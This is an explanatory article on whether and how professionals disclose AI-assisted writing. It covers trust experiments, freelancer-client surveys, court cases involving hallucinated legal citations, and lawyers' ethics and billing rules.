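In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of research summaries. The 69 readers, who had machine-learning backgrounds, preferred human-written summaries that a model had edited and gave the lowest ratings to those a model had written from the full paper. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which was small even when it was new, so a current model would probably do better at writing from scratch. Readers were confident that they could tell the versions apart but could not do so reliably, and their guesses about who had written a summary affected their ratings.

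### Why the results differ

Most of these findings are compatible because the experiments measured different effects. Blind studies measure how AI changes the text, while disclosure studies measure how people react to learning that it was used. A model's edits can make an email clearer, but readers may trust the sender somewhat less if the sender discloses them.

| Experiment | Type of writing | What readers knew | Result |
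|---|---|---|---|
| Schilke and Reimann | Dismissal notice | ChatGPT drafted it, or nothing about AI | Less trust after disclosure |
| Sahebi and colleagues | Work email | AI helped, or the sender wrote it alone | No significant difference in trust |
| Sahebi and colleagues | Work email | AI wrote it without oversight, or the sender wrote it alone | Much less trust in the sender of AI text |
| Nakano and colleagues | Letters, reports, stories and other texts | Nothing at first, then a percentage written by AI | Lower ratings, especially for interpersonal writing |
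| Joos and colleagues | LinkedIn posts | Nothing | No average difference in trust |
| Röttger and colleagues | Political opinions | Nothing | AI-assisted writers seem more confident and educated |

The two studies in the last rows also used different kinds of writers. The LinkedIn posts came from people who write for a professional audience, so a model had less to improve. The British participants were ordinary adults, and AI changed readers' impressions most when a person's own writing was weak.

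Trust in a text also differs from trust in its sender. Joos and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Yang in which labeling content as AI-generated did not significantly affect its credibility. Akpinar and colleagues cite work by Rae in which labeling someone as an AI user did not change readers' trust in the quality of the text, but made the person seem less qualified and less hardworking. Similarly, a client may accept every figure in a report but doubt that the consultant's work justified the fee.

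Some disclosures of AI use reduce readers' trust and others do not, according to *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), which compared news articles that had no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option of seeing more. News readers have no personal relationship with the writer, but professionals could similarly put a single sentence in the covering email and offer to explain how they used AI.

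### Wrongful suspicion

Writers who don't use AI can also lose trust if readers suspect that they do. In the LinkedIn experiment, participants judged 22% of the human-written posts, which dated from before 2020, to be AI-altered. They correctly identified 43% of the AI-altered posts.

At these error rates, many suspicions will be wrong. Suppose 33 of every 100 messages in an office are AI-altered and a reader considers each one carefully. The reader would suspect about 14 of the AI-altered messages and 15 of the 67 human ones, so more than half of the suspicions would be wrong. Most people don't examine every message this way, which gives all writers some protection from suspicion. Joos and colleagues cite earlier research on Airbnb profiles in which suspicion of AI lowered trust when readers thought the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing, but not when they thought AI had written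 them all.

Some people may attract more suspicion of AI use than others. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) reports three experiments in which participants assessed press releases supposedly written by freelance marketers. The researchers varied the freelancers' names and photographs. They found some evidence that participants suspected men more than women, and freelancers with East and Southeast Asian names more than those with names common among white Americans. They did not find similar evidence when they compared Black and white men.

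Kadoma and colleagues found no sign that suspicion of AI use harmed any of these groups more than others. Readers who suspected AI rated the writing lower in quality, and they were less willing to hire people whose work they rated poorly. The researchers did not assign suspicion at random, so low opinions of the writing may partly have caused the suspicion. For example, someone who finds a press release bland may conclude that AI wrote it. But even if each suspicion does the same harm to everyone, a group that is suspected more often is harmed more often.

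This puts people who write in a second language in a difficult position. In the British study, AI help made writers much more likely to come across as native English speakers. Such help is especially useful to someone with a good argument and awkward grammar, but that person's name may make readers suspect AI whether or not they used it.

Research cited in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people judge novices more harshly than established professionals for work they think is AI-generated. An experienced consultant can sometimes present AI use as efficiency, while a new one may seem unable to do the work.

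### What freelancers and their clients expect

Hwang and colleagues studied disclosure of AI use between freelancers and clients. They interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed another 100 freelancers and 145 clients. Freelancers most often said they would disclose AI use only if a client asked.

| Approach to disclosure | Freelancers interviewed |
|---|---|
| Only if the client asks | 16 |
| With reassurance that AI played a supporting role | 9 |
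| Depends on the project or client | 8 |
| Openly and from the start | 5 |
| Never | 3 |

Most of those who kept quiet about using AI did so because they thought it was too ordinary to mention, not because they feared how clients would react. Nearly two-thirds believed clients could usually recognize it in the finished work. One treated a client's failure to object as "a silent 'yes'". Clients were less sure they could spot AI, rating their confidence at 3.11 out of 5. The LinkedIn results suggest that clients are right to doubt their ability, and that many who raise no objection have not noticed the AI.

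Clients and freelancers also disagreed about who should raise the subject of AI use. About 26% of clients expected freelancers to disclose it without being asked, but only 9% of freelancers said they would. Disclosure seemed unnecessary to 41% of clients, but a freelancer who says nothing doesn't know in advance which clients will be disappointed.

Freelancers and clients disagreed about what counts as minor AI use. Both considered proofreading and condensing text minor. Freelancers said the same about drafting emails, but clients considered it major if the email was going to customers or an employer. A freelancer could therefore sincerely think they were following a rule that allows AI "for minor tasks" when the client would think they had broken it.

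Written policies did not solve this. The researchers showed 100 more freelancers the clients' actual AI policies and asked what the policies allowed. Freelancers thought restrictive policies allowed more than the clients intended and permissive ones allowed less. When a policy allowed AI for some tasks, most clients saw no need for disclosure, but about half of the freelancers thought they should disclose their use anyway. When a policy banned AI, clients expected freelancers to report violations, but freelancers often saw the ban as a reason to say nothing, since disclosure would mean admitting they had broken the rules.

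Many policies also gave vague instructions, such as to use AI "with common sense". The researchers recommend concrete examples and reporting requirements that increase with the amount of AI involvement. A client could write that AI may proofread anything, but that the freelancer must disclose when it drafts text that customers will see. This would take about a minute to write and would prevent the misunderstanding about emails. Practice also seems to help, since freelancers who had worked under explicit AI policies before were better at interpreting new ones.

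### What colleagues expect of one another

Colleagues have to use each other's work and, unlike clients, usually cannot cancel a contract or ask for a refund. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed another 1,534 about the qualities they value in a co-worker. Of those surveyed, 732 rated these qualities for human colleagues and 802 rated the same qualities for AI.

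The employees wanted people to remain responsible for results. They rated the importance of a group of qualities that included owning the outcome, supporting the team and sharing credit at an average of 4.29 out of 5 for human colleagues and 3.82 for AI. Many of the lower ratings for AI reflected a belief that it should not have this role. In 59% of their explanations about AI for the qualities they valued more in people, employees said that accountability had to stay with humans. One employee wrote that people "need to stand behind what they produce", both for quality and so that they learn from it.

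Respondents also wanted AI to show its sources, its uncertainty and the basis for its answers more than they wanted this from people. They could often get the same information from a human colleague by asking. But an employee who forwards an AI-written analysis without understanding it cannot answer the recipient's questions about it, and the recipient cannot question the model that wrote it.

Choudhuri and colleagues use the term "AI work etiquette" for what coworkers owe each other when they prepare, share and take responsibility for AI-supported work. They argue that designers of workplace tools should pay as much attention to the people who receive such work as to those who produce it. These obligations go beyond disclosing AI use. Someone who says that AI wrote a report but cannot defend its conclusions still leaves others to check it, and a good deal of workslop arises this way.

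All the respondents worked for a company that makes AI products and uses them routinely, and many of the researchers work there too. Employees elsewhere may object more to AI use itself, but they probably care at least as much about whether somebody takes responsibility for the result.

### When staying silent pays

A writer who does not disclose AI use avoids a small, likely loss of trust now but risks a larger one later if the use is exposed. Schilke and Reimann conclude that disclosure may be the better policy because exposure is the worst outcome. Whether it is better for a particular writer depends on how likely exposure is.

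Some invented numbers show how the choice works. Suppose that disclosing AI use costs a consultant 10 points of a client's trust, that exposure costs 25, and that undiscovered AI use costs nothing. The expected cost of silence is the chance of exposure multiplied by 25. Silence and disclosure cost the same when:

break-even chance of exposure = 10 ÷ 25 = 40%

Below 40%, silence costs the consultant less trust on average, and above 40%, disclosure does. The result changes a great deal with the size of the penalties:

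| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Cost of exposure | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure is only slightly worse | 10 | 12 | 83% |
| Original example | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| Exposure ends the relationship | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Reader barely minds the disclosure | 2 | 25 | 8% |

The last row may describe a work email that AI helped to refine, a case where Sahebi and colleagues found little or no penalty in their Macquarie University experiment. If being found out would harm the sender much more than that, telling the reader is a precaution with little downside. Senders are most tempted to stay silent when disclosure would harm them most, as with a personal message or a text that a model wrote almost entirely, but readers also seem to care most about knowing in those cases.

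One message is rarely the whole story. If each undisclosed draft has a 1% chance of exposure, silence looks safe for any single email. But for a consultant who sends one such draft a week, the chance of at least one exposure in a year is:

1 − 0.99<sup>52</sup> ≈ 41%

That is just above the 40% break-even point in the original example, assuming one disclosure at the start of the project would have covered all 52 drafts. If the consultant had to disclose for every draft and lost more trust each time, not disclosing would again look better.

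The freelancers Hwang and colleagues interviewed made a rougher version of this calculation. They thought that few clients strongly objected to AI and that the gains in speed outweighed the risk, and one said it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". None described a conflict with a client over AI. But a freelancer who assumes the client already knows may not realize there is a risk to weigh. If the client did not know and finds out from someone else, the freelancer can appear to have concealed the AI use without meaning to.

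Suspicion slightly weakens the case for not disclosing AI use. If there is a 20% chance that the client in the original example suspects AI without ever confirming it, and this suspicion loses the writer five points, staying silent loses an extra point on average. The break-even chance falls from 40% to 36%. Writers who use no AI face the same risk of suspicion and cannot avoid it by disclosing anything.

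The calculation in the table covers only the writer's reputation. It omits the money a client can lose by following advice in an unchecked report, even if the client never learns that a model drafted it. Professional rules or a contract may also require disclosure, even when the writer would benefit from staying silent.

### Strangers and long-standing clients

Most of these experiments asked people to judge a stranger from one short text. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that their work concerns trust in first encounters and may not apply to established relationships. The participants knew the warehouse director only from the dismissal notice, so the mention of ChatGPT was a large part of their evidence. A client who has worked with the same lawyer for ten years has much better evidence of the lawyer's effort and judgment, so one sentence about AI should matter less.

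However, undisclosed AI drafting may be riskier in long relationships. A long-standing client who discovers that one letter of advice was an undisclosed AI draft may start to question all the earlier ones. Long relationships also give people more opportunities to find out, through a prompt accidentally left in a document or a remark from a colleague.

In a study of professionals who worked together remotely (Nkembuh, 2025, cited by Sahebi and colleagues), AI-mediated communication reduced trust at first, but appropriate openness about the AI was associated with greater satisfaction in negotiations and stronger working relationships. A writer who expects to work with the same client for years may therefore gain more from disclosing AI use than the experiments with strangers suggest, particularly if they disclose it before the client has a reason to ask.

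## Undisclosed drafting that failed: court and business cases

Clients and judges often discover undisclosed AI drafting because the document contained an error. The court rulings, apologies and refunds that follow provide more detail about these failures than any experiment, since a judge can ask who drafted, signed and checked a document.

The documents in these cases failed in up to three ways. Some cited invented sources or misreported real ones. Some went out without anyone comparing them with their sources. Some presented words, feelings or judgments as belonging to someone who did not supply them. These failures can occur separately. An unchecked brief may happen to be accurate, and an error-free message can still offend people because a model wrote it.

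### What case reports leave out

An invented citation enters the public record only if the writer misses it, an opponent or judge notices it, the judge mentions it in a written decision, and somebody finds that decision. Suppose 1,000 filings contain an invented case. If opponents and judges notice 40% of them, judges write about half of those, and half of the resulting decisions become public, a researcher can find only 100. If opponents and judges become more alert and notice 80%, the count doubles to 200, even though lawyers are no more careless.

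Harmless uses leave no record. Presumably few of the California civil suits that KQED reports as showing signs of AI will lead to a ruling about AI. Case reports are therefore good evidence of how failures happen, but not of how often. They are even less complete for business, where no opponent is paid to check a report's sources and a company can correct a mistake privately.

### The count of court decisions

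The main record of AI errors in court is a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in April 2025. It held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. One entry can include many false citations.

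Most of the cases involve self-represented litigants, but Hicks reports that more than 800, or about a third, involve licensed lawyers. The lawyers' share is lower in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), which provisionally classifies 18% of its 100 incidents as involving lawyers, 64% as involving people or companies without a lawyer, and 18% as mixed or unclear. Some of the incidents are suspected or disputed, so not every entry is an established use of AI.

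Neither split shows which group makes mistakes more often, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group files. Lawyers have less excuse, because self-represented litigants usually have no access to commercial legal databases and many do not know that a model can invent a case.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. Judges may also have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them. Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin adds cases that were missed. The four quarters total 1,390 cases, which leaves 944 from before 2026, but the database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked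 Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin has found more than 200 older cases since then and will probably find more from recent months too.

People who follow these cases disagree about how serious the total is. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Lee, a barrister, has said that the known British cases may be a small fraction of the total, because many lower courts never publish their decisions. Both could be right, because even several times the few thousand known cases would be a very small share of everything courts receive.

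### Five ways to get a citation wrong

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to prove what the law is, so a false citation can mislead a court about the law. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts these errors into five types.

| Type of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | The citation matches no real decision | A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" |
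| Mismatched name | The name and the reference number belong to different cases | A lawyer's reference for *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* led to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Wrong page | The case is real, but the cited page does not support the point | The researchers' test changes page 514 to page 511 |
| False quotation | The quoted words are not in the decision | A plaintiff in Colorado misquoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a Supreme Court case |
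| Misrepresented content | The decision does not support the claim | A defense lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about defamation that it does not contain |

A lookup tool catches nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but somebody has to open the decision to find the other errors.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could do this checking. They inserted errors into excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, added examples of AI-generated case summaries, and gave five models search tools. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because page numbers are hard to find outside paid databases.

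It also raised many false alarms. The researchers report an F1 score of 55.0%, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct (precision). If both figures cover the same citations, we can work out the precision:

0.55 = 2 × precision × 0.844 ÷ (precision + 0.844), so precision ≈ 41%

About six in ten flags would then have been wrong. That many false flags may be acceptable for a lawyer who looks up every flagged citation, but not for a court that wants to reject briefs automatically. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, which would probably do better.

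In another experiment, the researchers gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model. The share of citations that were nonexistent or mismatched fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Even the lowest rate is a problem in a long document. If errors are independent, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one false one is:

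at 1.23% per citation: 1 − 0.9877<sup>20</sup> ≈ 22%

at 6.57% per citation: 1 − 0.9343<sup>20</sup> ≈ 74%

Newer models also cited more cases per document, and those cases were less famous and so harder to check. Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem is not correcting itself and that hallucinated filings are growing steadily. But their chart shows a running total of filings, which cannot go down, and their newest model is a year old. Their conclusion fits the record up to the end of 2025 better than it fits Charlotin's figures for 2026.

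### *Mata v. Avianca*

In the best-known case, a passenger sued the airline Avianca over an injury. When Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim, one of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to research the reply. The firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases. He was not admitted to practice in that court, so a colleague signed the brief. The colleague had not read the cases it cited.

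At least six of those cases did not exist. Avianca's lawyers could not find them and told the court, which ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies. The passenger's lawyers submitted what looked like the opinions, but ChatGPT had generated those too. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes.

In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to Charlotin's entry on the case, the judge punished them mainly for standing by the false cases after others had questioned them. Withdrawing the brief at the first warning might have limited the damage to a minor embarrassment.

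The lawyers divided the work in an ordinary way, and the judge would have had no reason to object if either of them had looked up the cases. The brief failed because it contained false content and neither lawyer reviewed it, and only the review was fully within their control. Asking ChatGPT about its own citation was not a real check, because the answer came from the same source as the error.

Some lawyers have kept making this mistake. The New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage* describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in the same federal district. Opposing counsel found 13 fake citations and fictitious quotations attributed to eight real cases in a defense brief, and suggested that AI might be responsible. The defendant's lawyer kept using the same flawed research methods and still did not check the citations.

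### Firms with policies and briefs with several signatures

The lawyers in *Mata* worked at a small firm and could say that the technology was new. Large firms with extensive research tools have since had similar failures. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prominent firms, apologized to a court in 2026 over AI errors in a filing. So did Richards, Layton & Finger, a leading Delaware firm, which asked the state's Chancery Court not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*.

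The Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger lawyer $2,500. The judge said the lawyer had shown a lack of care by failing to verify the brief, but decided not to penalize the firm (Bureau of AI, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*).

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same case. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The brief attributed made-up quotations to real cases. After learning this, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

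In Liu and colleagues' terms, the correction turned false quotations into misrepresented content, which is harder to detect. A search for the quoted words would have exposed the original brief, but finding the errors in the corrected one required reading the decisions. The lawyer probably treated the problem as one of formatting and never went back to check what the cases had decided. Ignorance of AI cannot explain the failure, because he knew the risks better than most.

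A brief with several signatures is not necessarily safer. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware ruled on a 2025 brief that contained authorities AI had invented. One of the three lawyers responsible was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the court's district who files documents with colleagues from elsewhere. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that he said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three had broken professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

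That seems fair to someone who had little time to read the brief and did not make excuses. It also shows how checking can get skipped when several people share the work. If each of three lawyers independently had a 60% chance of catching a false citation, it would get past all of them about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If each assumes another has checked, it gets through every time. A firm can avoid this by making one named person responsible for opening every cited case and giving that person the brief a day before the deadline.

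Opposing lawyers are a useful last check on false citations, as Avianca's lawyers showed, but they can make the same mistake. In a Mississippi case in June 2026, both sides had filed false citations. A lawyer who relies on unchecked AI output to answer a brief is not very likely to notice that the brief relies on it too, so the judge has to do the research for both sides.

### Cases in England and Wales

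In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched the year's published judgments in England and Wales and shared the results with the Guardian. The search found at least 25 cases affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Lee's collection is larger mainly because it covers the whole United Kingdom over a longer period and includes suspected incidents.

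In two of the cases, lawyers relied on legal authorities that did not exist. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had made up and attributed to a senior judge. In an insolvency case, a junior solicitor used a chatbot to research a point of law and took a quotation from a statute that did not exist. The judge read the chat logs and found that the tool had produced "nonsense".

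The Divisional Court's June 2025 judgment in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* had already described the underlying problem as a failure to check work. It concerned two cases in which lawyers had put false material before a court, and it refers to arguments and witness statements "which are not then checked". In one case, the solicitor had relied on and signed legal research done by his own client, who had no legal training, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist.

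AI text can also burden a court even when nothing in it is false. Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the Guardian that judges now receive "a rambling 60 pages" where a lawyer would have written three. The barristers Dolan and Hill (2026) write in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that AI citations are more often accurate but irrelevant than invented. A database of hallucinations would not include the irrelevant citations.

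### A false citation in a prosecutor's file

A case involving the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, shows how long an error can remain in a document that no opponent has seen. Solicitors for a boy accused of committing an offense when he was 11 had asked the CPS to reconsider its decision to charge him.

Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that a senior prosecutor decided on April 21, 2026 to continue the prosecution. Her written reasons referred three times to a 2024 appeal decision called *R v J*. The chief prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. On October 7, the CPS gave the written reasons to the boy's lawyers, who discovered that *R v J* did not exist.

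The error had gone undetected through one internal approval and more than five months on file. The prosecutor said she had meant a different case, decided in 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal principles she had drawn from *R v J* were not in the 2009 case either. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome. Rose (2026) notes in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the judges did not explain how the citation had got into the record.

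The judgment does not mention AI. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI summary that appeared during an internet search, and the CPS said only that the error arose from online legal research. If the Guardian is right, the prosecutor may not have thought she was using AI. Requiring every cited case to come from a legal database would have caught the error, but requiring staff to declare chatbot use probably would not have.

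The CPS had also admitted earlier in the year to putting hallucinated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. The errors were found before the hearing, and the judge said they had no effect on the argument or the judgment.

### A victim statement written with Copilot

Another English case, *R v Gibson*, involved a victim personal statement rather than invented law. In these statements, victims tell the court how a crime has affected them. According to Dolan and Hill, the police officer who had to prepare the statement uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". The officer quoted the sentencing guideline in the instructions and asked for a statement that would put the offense in the higher category of harm and make a judge weep.

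The statement drew on what the victim had said, but the Court of Appeal thought it read like advocacy. The sentencing judge had apparently recognized this and relied on only two facts from her interview, that the attacker wore a balaclava and that she feared he would kill her. The court therefore concluded that the statement had not lengthened the sentence. But it called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that no criminal case should rely on a statement prepared this way. The police removed the officer from frontline duties and began an investigation.

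Police officers and lawyers have long written statements for witnesses, and Dolan and Hill stress that this is proper. The statement has to be the witness's own uninfluenced account, and the witness has to read it or hear it read and adopt it as true. The officer asked Copilot to choose the emphasis and emotion that would produce a longer sentence for the defendant, then presented the result as the victim's own account. Using Copilot only to put the victim's answers in order and correct the grammar would have done little harm.

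A statement can be accurate line by line and still give a false impression of the speaker, so checking each sentence against the transcript would not have solved this problem. The statement could also have hurt the victim, because a judge who suspects a performance may discount the parts she meant.

Disclosing the use of AI does not always prevent words from being attributed to the wrong person. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) describes an Arizona case in which the family of a man who had been shot dead showed the court an AI recreation of him forgiving the defendant, in words his sister had imagined. The court knew the video was artificial, but the judge called it genuine and treated the forgiveness as coming from the victim's heart. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. It objected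 that the video presented the sister's words as the victim's own, and held that disclosure did not fix this. The objection would not have applied if she had read the same words aloud as her own belief about her brother.

### Deloitte's reports for two governments

In the best-documented business case, Australia's federal employment department paid Deloitte Australia about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalizes welfare recipients. The department published Deloitte's report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book by one of his colleagues that he had never heard of and that was outside her field. The book did not exist, and neither did some of the other research the report cited. The report also included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

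Rudge alerted the press in August. In October the department posted a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used a model supplied by Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The new version had 127 references, down from 141. Deloitte agreed to repay the last installment of its fee and said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

That defense is awkward for Deloitte. If the recommendations are just as sound without the missing sources, those sources never supported them, and the client paid for references that only looked like evidence. If the recommendations did depend on the sources, someone should have redone the analysis as well as removing the references. Deloitte may well have based its main conclusions on its own examination of the system, but a reader could not tell which parts of the report came from that examination.

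Late disclosure made this worse. If Deloitte had disclosed its use of the model in July, the department's officials could have asked which sections it was used for and checked those first. By October, Deloitte appeared to be disclosing it because it had been caught, and Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations.

A second case followed within weeks. In November 2025 the Independent, a Canadian news site, reported that a Deloitte health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador cited research papers that did not exist. The province had paid almost C$1.6 million for the plan. Deloitte Canada said that AI had not written the report and that staff had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations. By that account AI wrote very little of the text, but citations are among the riskiest things to ask a model for.

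Both reports reached the public because governments had commissioned and published them. Companies keep most consulting reports to themselves, and an executive reading one in private is unlikely to know the supposed author of a footnote. Rudge did, which was luck. A client can rely less on luck by choosing ten references at random before paying the final invoice. If a tenth of the references are false, as 14 out of 141 would be, the chance of finding at least one is:

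1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%

With 20 references, it is 88%.

### Vanderbilt's condolence email

In February 2023, a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. Three days later, an office for diversity and inclusion at Vanderbilt University emailed students about looking after one another. At the bottom of the email, the office credited ChatGPT as the source of the paraphrased text.

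Students were angry that people whose job was to care about them had used ChatGPT to express that care. One of the administrators who had signed the email apologized the next day, calling the use of ChatGPT poor judgment. The email cited no false source, and the administrators had been open about how they wrote it. Its advice was bland, but so is much of what universities send out after a tragedy.

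This fits the experiments in which readers minded AI most in personal messages and apologies. It also shows a drawback of disclosure, because without that last line, most students would probably have skimmed the email and forgotten it.

The email contained no errors, so better checking would not have helped them. They could have sent two plain sentences of their own, saying that they were shocked and where students could go to talk to someone.

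## Professional duties and disclosure rules

A university administrator who sends an AI-written condolence email is accountable to an employer and to the people who read it. A lawyer who sends an AI-written draft is also accountable to a regulator, and sometimes to a judge, under duties much older than language models. Consultants and managers have fewer such duties, and what they must disclose depends mostly on their contracts and, in the European Union, on a new labeling law.

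### How lawyers' existing duties apply

American regulators have mostly applied their existing conduct rules to AI. The American Bar Association's ethics committee did so in July 2024 in Formal Opinion 512, which interprets the model rules that most states have adopted in some form. The opinion is not binding, but it has been influential. The Alabama State Bar, for example, cites it and says that AI creates no new ethical duties.

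The State Bar of California has since issued more detailed advice. Its *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced a 2023 version and also covers AI agents, which can carry out tasks without a prompt for each step.

Suppose an associate uses a model to draft a letter advising a client whether to end a lease early. The duty of competence requires the associate to understand the tool's weaknesses and check its output. California's bar adds that the lawyer must keep control of the strategy as well as catch invented cases. If the draft recommends paying to leave the lease, the associate has to decide whether that is good advice, even if every case it cites is real.

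The American Bar Association's ethics committee requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into an AI tool that learns from user input. A standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough. California's bar also forbids lawyers from entering confidential information into a tool that poses a material risk to its confidentiality, unless the client has given informed consent.

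The partner has a duty to supervise, which includes setting a clear AI policy and training staff. The associate must still use independent judgment and follow the conduct rules, even if a partner says otherwise. California's bar says that lawyers must not let an AI agent give legal advice or file documents without meaningful review. If the lease dispute reaches court, the duty of candor makes the lawyer responsible for the truth of everything submitted. The lawyers in most of the sanctions cases breached this duty.

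These rules do not require lawyers to tell every client about AI. The ABA committee says lawyers must disclose its use if the client asks or the engagement terms require it, and must consult the client if the output will influence a significant decision. California's bar says only that a lawyer "must consider" disclosure, for instance when AI materially affects decisions. Lawyers can therefore still do a good deal of drafting with AI without disclosing it, especially for routine letters.

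California may go further and amend its conduct rules to address AI. A committee of the State Bar of California has released proposed amendments for public comment. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, 2026, cover verification, client consent and fees, among other subjects. The association is a voluntary body, so its guidelines are only advisory.

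### What a lawyer can bill

Lawyers' fees must be reasonable. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour can charge only for the time worked. If a lawyer charges $400 an hour and a task that used to take five hours now takes two, including prompting and checking, the bill falls from $2,000 to $800.

| How the lawyer bills | Client pays | Earned per hour worked | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
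| Five hours, no AI | $2,000 | $400 | Yes |
| Two hours with AI | $800 | $400 | Yes |
| Two hours with AI, billed as five | $2,000 | $1,000 | No |
| Old flat fee, two hours with AI | $2,000 | $1,000 | Possibly unreasonable |
| Lower flat fee, two hours with AI | $1,400 | $700 | Probably |

A lawyer with enough work can bill the three saved hours to other clients and still earn $2,000 in five hours. A lawyer without more work loses $1,200, or 60% of the income from this task, which is a reason to avoid AI or raise the hourly rate. The rate would have to reach $1,000 to make up the whole loss, and few clients would agree to that.

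Flat fees are more controversial. The ABA committee said that charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomes much of the opinion but argues that it "misfires" on fees. That criticism has some merit, because a client who agrees to pay $2,000 owes no more if the task takes longer than expected, so it seems one-sided to expect a reduction when it takes less time. But the client may have accepted $2,000 only because they thought the work would take most of a day.

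The State Bar of California is more accommodating and suggests that lawyers consider flat fees for predictable work, with the time savings built into a competitive price. It also says fee agreements should explain how AI affects the rates. Lawyers should normally absorb the cost of AI subscriptions as overhead. They can charge a client for a specialized tool used on that client's matter only if the fee agreement says so, and they cannot add a markup without the client's informed written consent.

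The way a lawyer bills may also affect how carefully they check. If the lawyer in the example spends another hour reading the cited cases, an hourly client pays $400 more. Under a flat fee, the lawyer earns nothing extra for that hour, so they are more tempted to skim.

### Disclosure and verification in American courts

A lawyer's signature on a federal court filing already certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Courts disagree about whether AI calls for anything more.

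Some courts require disclosure of AI use. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by an official body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, quotes two American examples. Since 2024, the federal court for northern Texas has required lawyers who prepare a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page. A magistrate judge in Pennsylvania issued a stricter order in May 2025. Anyone who uses generative AI for a filing in that judge's cases must name the tool, explain how they used it, identify the AI-generated portions and certify that they verified every citation. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court filings* (October 2026) reported a new disclosure requirement in Cherokee County, Georgia.

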